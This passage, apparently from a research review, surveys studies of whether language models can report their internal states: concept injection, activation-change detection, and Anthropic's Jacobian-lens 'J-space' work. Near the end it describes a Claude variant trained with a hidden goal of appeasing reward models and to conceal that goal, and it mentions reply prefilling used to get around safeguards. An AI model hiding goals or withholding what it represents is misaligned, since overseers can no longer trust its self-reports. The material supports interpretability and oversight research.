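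Most of the apparent effect therefore didn't depend on matching the right options to the right states. The control may be too strict, because a mixture of real differences between hints probably still contains some information about the options. Eftekharizadeh calls it a stress test and notes that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure links. Still, a researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would have counted the Llama result as evidence of access.

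### A pass with two qualifications

Eftekharizadeh then ran the same test on Llama-3.2-1B, which passed. Replacing the direction gave a score of 0.00047. Scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of this effect, and random directions 1 to 4 percent. The result held in all three runs, but only for replacement, not erasure.

However, the edits differed in size. The replacement changed the state about three times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled ones, and about twelve times as much as along the random ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equal edits would raise the scrambled directions' share to very roughly 40 to 65 percent, a range that includes the limit of one half. Eftekharizadeh reports the imbalance but does not adjust the scores for it.

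The replacement hint also differed from the original in two ways. It named a different option, and it contradicted the answer that the model had to explain, whereas the original hint agreed with that answer. The explanation might have responded to the contradiction rather than to which option the expert had named. Even without these problems, the pass is weak evidence of access because the effect was only about 0.05% of the natural effect.

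### Not established is weaker than absent

Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established". The favorable measurements did not show that the explanations used the hint's representation, and the failed tests did not rule this out. Those tests covered only particular edits at particular places, and the explanations might use information spread over several positions or stored in a form that a single direction can't capture. The text of the explanations did not settle the question either, because the edits were so small that they almost never changed it.

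An edit in an early layer might have little effect on the explanation even if the hint strongly shapes it. The edits were in layer 2 or 3, where the hinted option was easiest to read, but the expert's sentence was still in the prompt. Later layers could attend to it again and restore what the edit had removed. The model could also attend to the sentence directly while writing the explanation, without using the state at the answer's position.

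*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* draws a similarly limited conclusion about arithmetic. Two ways of editing the activations failed to locate where a model represents a carry, but the paper does not conclude that the model has no information about the carry.

Eftekharizadeh avoided choosing a layer by how much an edit there changed the explanation, because searching for the most favorable layer would have biased the test. A later study could choose the layer where an edit most changes the model's answer, then test on new questions whether the same edit changes the explanation. The edit would then target a state the model is known to have used, which choosing a layer for readability does not guarantee.

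## Can a model tell when its internal state has been changed?

When a model explains an ordinary answer, researchers usually don't know enough about the computation to judge the explanation. But if they change the model's activations themselves, they know what an accurate report would mention. If they don't change the prompt, the model can't detect the change from the text.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models this way. Lindsey, who was also the first author of the Dallas study, calls the method concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations in an unrelated conversation:

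$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation for the concept $c$, $\bar{a}$ is the average for other words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently.

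Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with the injection at the most favorable strength and in the most favorable layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to detect one.

Most injections therefore went unreported. The model tended to miss weak ones, while strong ones dominated its text. Sometimes the injected concept affected the reply even though the model denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

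Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make a model say yes. They did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered no. But detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

### What would count as introspection?

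Lindsey sets four criteria that a report must meet to demonstrate what the paper calls introspective awareness.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the internal state is true | Claude says that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did | A model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to |
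| Internality | The state affects the description without passing through text the model has written | A model notices that it keeps mentioning bread |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words | An injected "love" pattern supplies the last word of "I am thinking about love" |

Grounding is close to what Eftekharizadeh calls causal access. The successful trials meet the grounding criterion because the prompt was the same with and without the injection. Lindsey ensured internality by requiring the model to report the injection before mentioning the concept.

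The evidence for the last criterion is indirect. A pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious link to answering yes to a question about injections. So the model presumably represents something about its own state before it answers, though perhaps only that the state is unusual.

### Did it mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary self-report. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and it usually replied that it was an accident.

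Lindsey then injected the "bread" pattern into the activations for the sentence that preceded the replaced answer. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional more often than when Lindsey injected the pattern for some other word. Injecting the "bread" pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model's reply therefore depended on what its activations had represented before the word appeared.

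This is better evidence that a self-report can draw on a stored state than Eftekharizadeh found for explanations of hinted answers. But the model also made up a reason for thinking of bread, so a reply that draws on a stored state could still be partly invented. The most effective layer also differed from the one in the first experiment, and Lindsey suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect themselves.

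### Eight open models at chance

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) took over 78,000 measurements on eight smaller models with public weights in August 2026. Ferrara zeroed, scaled, replaced or added noise to parts of the activations, rather than injecting concepts, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without changing anything.

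Ferrara measured detection by AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose each reply gets a score $g$ for how strongly it reports a change. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from a trial with a change scores higher than one from a sham trial, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{change}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{change}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

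If the replies are only yes or no, this score equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$, where $H$ is the share of changes that the model reports and $F$ is its false-alarm rate. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A model that reported 20 percent of changes and never raised a false alarm would score 0.6.

Ferrara's result was about 0.5007, so the models said yes only 0.14 percentage points more often when their internal state had been changed. This figure comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The test of all eight models also found performance at chance, but it had only 508 usable pairs. Two of the eight models gave so few readable answers that together they contributed only 22 of those pairs.

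The two main models failed in opposite ways. In the eight-model test, Qwen answered no in every readable trial, while Mistral answered yes in about 95 percent of the trials with a change and 89 percent of the sham trials. However, Qwen's stated confidence in its answer averaged 0.86 when the answer was correct and 0.62 when it was wrong. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such estimates, so it may be somewhat inflated.

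Probes did far better than the models at detecting the changes. At the layer where Ferrara made the change, a probe distinguished changed activations from unchanged ones with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75 percent in Mistral. At the later layers Ferrara tested, probes made no errors on the 48 held-out activations. Ferrara concludes that the information is available but is lost between the internal state and the verbal report.

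The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which learned from 144 labeled examples while the models received none. When Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen on 800 examples, it correctly identified all 100 changes and all 100 sham trials in a new test. The training and the test used only one kind of change, which replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random pattern. Still, the result shows that a model of this size can learn to report such a change. Qwen may have failed at first because nothing in its original training had required it to use this information.

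### A gap that closes during training

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap between probes and reports as a model learned. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish versions saved at many points during training. They gave the model nine short numbered sentences, added a pattern to the activations for one of them, and asked which one they had altered, so a guess had a one in nine chance of being right. The pattern was four times as large as a typical activation and was added at layer 0, the first layer.

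Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe could identify the altered sentence with 98.3 percent accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing. In the released base model, which had no further training as an assistant, the probe reached 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The model had learned to report the location without any training on questions about its own activations.

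When Rubin and colleagues made the same change at layer 6, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent. That is still well above chance, but a researcher who had tested only layer 6 would have judged the model much less capable. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 for the main comparison after trying many settings. Layer 0 may work so well because a large disturbance in the first layer resembles garbled text, which models encounter in training.

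Because the layer matters, Ferrara's result also needs caution, since most of its evidence comes from changes at layer 16. Ferrara did test three of the models with changes at layers from 8 to 31 and found nothing better than chance. But those models were much smaller than OLMo 3 32B, and Ferrara mainly asked them whether anything had changed, not which sentence had.

Rubin and colleagues also found that a probe could locate the altered sentence in an untrained network with 37.2 percent accuracy, compared with 11.3 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Attention passes a disturbance on to later positions even when the weights are random, so a probe's success is weak evidence that a model represents the fact that someone has changed it. The model's own success at locating the change is also less impressive, because it may only require reading a trace that is already easy to find.

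### Is it only noticing something odd?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that models can pass such tests without introspecting, for example by relying on the input. In an earlier experiment by another group, models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels equally well from the words of the input alone. This objection does not apply to concept injection, where the words stay the same.

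Singh and colleagues object that a model undergoing concept injection might notice only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so the results can't distinguish a model that detects interventions from one that detects anything unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

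Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many real injections and raised few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also often reported an injection on the "obsessed" trials. This mistake is understandable because the only other available answer was that nothing had happened. The researchers then added a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama still performed close to chance and mostly answered that its activations had been manipulated, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

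Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting injections doesn't prove models have introspection, though they don't conclude that models lack it. They compare such detection to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations become unusually large. The message would be reliable, but the program wouldn't represent its own state in any interesting sense.

Whether noticing an anomaly should count as introspection depends partly on the definition. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that it should if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. But a model that can report only that something is odd can't supply an intermediate quantity that its explanation left out, because it would have to identify what the injected thought was about.

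### Three quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, to test whether the models could detect the change. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none (30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

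When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Both models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, as when someone half remembers a word.

The timing of the guesses also supports this. Qwen often reported the injection with its first word and made wrong guesses about the concept after about 12 words. Correct guesses came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. In another test, the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen still reported the injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been at layer 50 or deeper. So Qwen may name the right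 concept because the injection is still pushing it towards that word.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, who may know that something has affected them and then invent an account of what it was. The evidence is weaker for injections at layers 20 to 40, where stopping the injection early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. The stored keys and values must have carried enough information to produce the right word. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this stored information can influence what a model writes without the model recognizing it.

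They also found a stronger tendency to say yes than Lindsey did. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injections more often than that at the same setting, so the tendency doesn't explain the whole effect, but the raw detection rates are probably too high.

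### How the report comes about

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. A group of features they call gates pushes the model to answer no, and these are active when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

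To test this, the researchers injected a concept but reset the main gate features to the values they have without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They also copied the gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one, and the model then reported an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time. The model's report therefore depends on the gate values, even when no concept has been injected.

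The gates mattered much less for naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model went on to name the right concept 57.7 percent of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this to 46.2 percent. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept are largely separate processes.

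Macar and colleagues also have a good argument against the idea that injections merely push the model towards "yes". If they did, reversing a pattern that leads to detection should push the model towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their patterns, then the opposite of that difference. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

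The base version of Gemma could not do this task, reporting an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, the ability first appeared after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. These results are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues, whose base model located changes well, because choosing the most disturbed of nine sentences requires only a comparison, whereas a yes-or-no question also requires the model to answer no when nothing has happened.

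Later training may also keep models from reporting what they detect. Macar and colleagues, suspecting that Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts, removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests. At a lower injection strength than in the gate tests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Lederman and Mahowald found that when models denied an injection, their middle layers often favored "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in runs without one, but later layers suppressed that answer. A model's "no" therefore doesn't show that it lacked information about the injection.

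Zou and colleagues studied attention instead, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens or not at all, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The model had to answer with its first token, so it couldn't learn anything from its own text. The models found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, though the researchers had selected concepts that worked well.

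Each attention layer has many separate units, called heads. Zou and colleagues found 32 heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two in a later layer that affect which position it reports. They then copied the first group's activity from a run with an injection at one position, and the second group's activity from a run with an injection at another. The models named the second position about 40 percent of the time and the first less than 5 percent of the time.

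Two of their controls bear on the anomaly objection. When the researchers put the concept word in the prompt without injecting anything, the models rarely picked out its position, so they were not just responding to an out-of-place word. Random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns were also not enough, which suggests that the models do more than check whether an activation is too large. But neither control is as confusing as a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept.

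### Would a model notice Texas?

A mechanism that detects anomalies could flag an injected "bread" because nothing in the conversation explains it. It would not flag Texas in the Dallas prompt, since the question calls for that concept. Opus 4.1 could therefore detect every injection and still be unable to report which intermediate quantities it had used in an ordinary answer.

The injections can also be much larger than anything the model would normally produce, as in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues. Lindsey points out that such injections never occur in training, so whatever mechanism detects them must have developed for another purpose. For the experiment with the replaced word, Lindsey suggests that the mechanism checks whether a reply matches what the model was about to write. This check would be useful because users can write the beginning of Claude's reply, sometimes to get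 around its safeguards. It would use natural intermediate quantities, although Lindsey tested it with an injected one.

Failure to detect planted changes may not predict failure to report ordinary quantities either. Ferrara asked models whether part of their computation had changed, a question that ordinary text gives them little practice in answering. Ferrara also couldn't ask them to name what was missing, because scaling or zeroing an activation doesn't remove any concept that the researcher can identify in advance. A model could fail all of Ferrara's tests and still be able to report Texas, because Texas has a name and the model already has ways of putting its representation of Texas into words.

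Some researchers avoid planted changes by training models to explain ordinary computations. Another option is to plant something the model would use, such as California in place of Texas. If the answer stayed "Austin", the model might still detect a mismatch, but that alone would not enable it to name California.

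## Which internal quantities can a model put into words?

An intermediate quantity can shape an answer even if its form makes it hard to put into words. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), partly a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they attend to, because it passes through short-term memory, but not the steps of a process that has become automatic. Someone working out 17 × 6 might say that ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, and the total is 102. They can't say how they found 42, because the number just came to mind. Ericsson and Simon thought that some studies had made people look ignorant of their own thinking by asking about things they had never attended to.

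Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that language models have a similar division between a small set of representations that a model can report and use for many purposes and a much larger amount of processing that it can't report so easily. The idea comes from a theory of the brain that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. Anthropic invited them to comment on the results. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) cite Ericsson and Simon's later work for the view that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking, and they suspect a similar limit in Claude.

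### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it slightly shifts the model's final-layer state at position $t$ and after. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much each number in the final state shifts for a small change in each number of the original activation. The researchers calculate it for 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and take the average:

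$$J_\ell = \text{average over passages, } t \text{ and } t' \ge t \text{ of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

The average matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to name a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger representation of a spider makes the model more likely to write "8". In most other texts, it wouldn't make "8" more likely, but it would often make the word "spider" more likely at some later point. Averaging over many texts therefore keeps the link to "spider" and mostly removes the link to "8".

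To read an activation $h$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, which gives its typical effect on the final state. They then apply the model's own last step, which normalizes the state and uses a grid of numbers, $W_U$, to turn it into a score for every token:

$$\text{scores} = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)$$

Sorting the scores produces a ranked list of words. For the prompt about the web-spinning animal, "spider" appears in the lists from the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

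The logit lens, which Zaman and Srivastava used to look for traces of a professor's hint, is the same calculation without $J_\ell$. It assumes that earlier layers represent words as the final layer does, and it often produces gibberish in layers where the Jacobian lens is readable. The tuned lens trains a translation for each layer to predict the model's output, but it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. In one example, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively deeper layers, while the tuned lens listed "red" from about a third of the way through the network.

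Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a public review at Anthropic's request, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later words. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether that word will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to come next, but it may well come up later.

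The method also gives every token its own direction in the activations at each layer, so researchers can edit a concept as well as read it. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how strongly the activation points along each token's direction, exchange these amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions.

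In the main experiments, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several directions can represent one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the lens at any point, with one or two in any single layer. The lens was readable from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end of the network, where it showed the next word of the output instead.

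### Saying what is there

Gurnee and colleagues tested verbal reports by asking the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This shows little by itself because, as the researchers acknowledge, the method selects directions for their effect on words, so some connection with speech is bound to exist. They therefore tested whether the rest of the model's representation of a concept would work as well. They used Lindsey's method to get a pattern for each concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance.

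The researchers then scaled the two parts to equal size and repeated the swaps across fourteen categories, such as sports and countries. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainders, which make up most of the representation, did so in only 5 percent. That effect also seems to have worked through the J-space, because it disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values.

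In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, began its reply with a statement that it had detected one, and let it supply the word. Without an injection, its most likely word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" at a comma in the question, which suggests the model was reading the word from there. When the researchers injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it reported lightning and did not write the word elsewhere in its reply. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials.

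This helps explain how a model can name an injected concept, but not how it detects an injection, because the researchers had supplied the detection half of the report. It also suggests that wrong guesses like Qwen's "apple" could be words that were already in a form the model could easily report when it was asked.

### The steps before an answer

Besides words a model is ready to output, the J-space contains many of the intermediate quantities that determine its answers. This is surprising because a model might be ready to output a word that plays no part in its reasoning.

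When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6" instead of "8". They tried swaps like this one, and like the swap of Texas for California, on 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate fact. Each time, they replaced that fact with a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

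The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, without the model using the intermediate step. But then it should work at the same depth as a swap of the answers themselves, and it took effect earlier, by about 17 percent at the median. Nanda considers a related possibility, that the model combines a general Frenchness with "capital city" to get Paris without first identifying France, but thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely too. However, in Nanda's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

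To check whether the J-space was special, the researchers found each intermediate fact without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same fact in different ways, then split the result into its J-space part and the rest, as before. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, although that part usually made up only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers kept the swap from altering the J-space.

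The model can also use the same direction to answer several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

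Multi-step arithmetic gave clearer results. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 first ranked top about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 at about 79 percent, and 49 only near the end. Using another method to change each number in the activations had the most effect at about the same depths.

Sonnet 4.5 used these numbers in the expected order. Each of the following swaps made the implied number much more likely:

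| Swap | Answer it implies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Inserting 63 has different effects depending on which number it replaces, so the model was calculating with the numbers and not just preparing to output them.

In the first addition, by contrast, the 21 appeared in the J-space already computed, and swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space. The results of the steps are in a form that the model can name, but the work inside a single step is not, which is close to what Ericsson and Simon described in people. This pattern would also fit Claude's failure to mention its estimate of 92 when it explained 36 + 59.

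But the researchers found 21 and 42 with the lens and did not ask the model which numbers it had computed on the way to 49. They also found "spider" with the lens and did not ask the model about it. Their tests of verbal report and multi-step reasoning used mostly different quantities, so the claim that the model could accurately report these steps is still an inference.

### What the model can do without the J-space

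Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space in general by removing its ten most active directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while the model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

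They then tested fourteen tasks. Even the strongest suppression barely affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, found an answer in a passage, classified sentiment or judged whether a sentence was grammatical. Its performance on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

Suppressing the J-space harmed free recall on trivia questions but not the recall that MMLU requires. The affected and unaffected tasks are not divided simply by difficulty, or by whether they require recall or reasoning. The researchers call the unaffected tasks automatic, but say they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space, so the label partly restates the finding that suppression did not harm those tasks.

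Suppression hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. METR similarly argues that a chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it as a scratchpad.

### Quantities outside the set

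Some quantities affect what a model writes without appearing in the J-space, and others appear there without affecting the current task. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to report several of these quantities.

| Quantity | What the model uses it for | In the lens during that task? | What happened when they asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | Deciding where to break the line | No | Numbers appeared in the lens, and the model answered correctly on nearly every trial |
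| Part of speech of the next word | Choosing the next word | No | "Adjective" appeared in the lens, and the model named it |
| Tense of a passage | Continuing in the right tense | No | "Past" appeared in the lens |
| Language of a passage | Continuing in Spanish | Yes | The model named the language |
| Formatting details, such as a section header | Processing the text correctly | Mostly no | The researchers report no such test |

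The character count is the best example. When the model continued a passage of fixed-width lines, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, and the line break did not move. When they asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. The model therefore used the J-space to report the count or reason about it, but not to break the line.

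The last row of the table is based on units that another network learned to pick out from the activations. At any layer, at most about 15 percent of them were clearly aligned with the J-space, after the researchers excluded those that only prepared the next word. Many of the others tracked formatting and syntax, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. A model might be able to report some of these too, if asked.

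A quantity outside the J-space can therefore still be reportable, much as people can attend to the color of a patch or to the paper it seems to come from, depending on the instructions. But in the tense and part-of-speech tests, the model saw the question before the passage and could prepare for it while reading. A question asked afterward cannot change the keys and values the model has already stored for the earlier text. The model may still be able to find the quantity in what it stored, or work it out again from the text. The experiments don't show which it would do, and the difference is crucial for explanations of past answers.

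### What the lens can miss

The most obvious limit is vocabulary, since each direction corresponds to a single token and many concepts take several. When the unstated step was photosynthesis, the lens showed only the fragment "phot". For longer words, the researchers built a second tool that averages the activations from passages leading up to a word. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the answer to a question about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". However, this tool needs a list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step.

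A rough estimate is harder still, because there may be no single word for it. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to examine a feature that contributes to an approximate sum and found that it favored a range of numbers. An estimate like Claude's might therefore appear in the lens only as a slight preference for many numbers, even if the model represents it clearly. When the lens shows nothing, the quantity may be unreportable, or the lens may be unsuited to detecting it.

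The lens also lists concepts without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of a correct inference or three loosely associated words. Some lists made no sense to the researchers.

Nanda considers the swaps convincing evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many parts of the network can use. But Nanda regards the J-space as only an approximation to this store, expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and would therefore use the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model and other methods to confirm them. The review also warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis" of such results. Nanda's group reproduced several of the findings in Qwen, but a forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, describes a failed attempt to replicate them in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

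In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long argue that the wide effects of the lens's directions inside the model are less surprising than they seem, because the lens picks out directions that strongly affect future words. Gurnee and colleagues found, for example, that the next layer's MLP amplified these directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. The commentators accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible. They are less sure that these belong to one system, because separate mechanisms for arithmetic, language and other tasks could each produce representations that the lens finds.

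### Ready to say, but not said

Anthropic's experiments show that when Claude names a concept, its J-space largely determines which one, but Claude can also leave out concepts that are there. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, goes beyond this evidence when it states that Claude will name the contents of its J-space when someone asks about its thoughts.

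In one experiment, the researchers found pairs of options, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, where Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, choosing the option it had rejected. Right after that choice, the word "BUT" became prominent in the lens. The model still argued for the imposed option in 88 percent of cases. It stopped in almost all the others, and it never switched back to the option it had preferred. When the researchers imposed a factual error instead, the model nearly always corrected the error or stopped. The lens therefore showed signs of an objection that the model could presumably have expressed but did not.

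The version of Claude with a hidden goal of appeasing reward models is a clearer case, because its trainers knew the goal. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its replies, even when it was asked only "What is 17 times 23?" Training had also taught the model to conceal the goal, so it did not disclose it, even though the goal was in a form the model could put into words.

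A model may even need to represent a concept in the J-space in advance to avoid naming it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 descriptions that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Suppressing the direction for "France" in the earlier part of the J-space's range hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But across 63 such descriptions, suppression made the model about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to avoid it.

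A report can also reflect the J-space and still be wrong. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the words of the question. The model then labeled the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. For the continuation, the model may have drawn on the J-space at the passage itself, which the researchers had not changed, but even then its report and its writing relied on different representations of the language.

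Even without a swap, "Spanish" appeared in the lens while the model continued the passage. If the model then explained that it had noticed the language and chosen to write in Spanish, it would be naming something represented in the J-space, but that representation might have had no effect on the writing.

Dehaene and colleagues compare this kind of gap to people inventing explanations for their own behavior, and cite Claude's account of addition as a possible example. They caution that the dissociation "isn't yet sufficiently documented" in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues do not report applying the lens while Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, so we don't know whether a carry was in the J-space when Claude wrote that it had carried the 1.

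## Can training or outside tools supply what reports leave out?

A model that leaves a quantity out of its explanations may just lack training in reporting it. Ferrara's small Qwen model, for example, failed to detect changes to its activations until it was trained on 800 examples. Some researchers have therefore trained models to report on themselves better. Others, instead of asking the model, have trained a second system to put its activations into words.

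### Preferences nobody had described

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences without ever stating them. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each. Each weight applied to one attribute, such as ceiling height. The decision-maker always chose the option $x$ with the higher score

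$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per decision-maker, and the weights never appeared in the training data.

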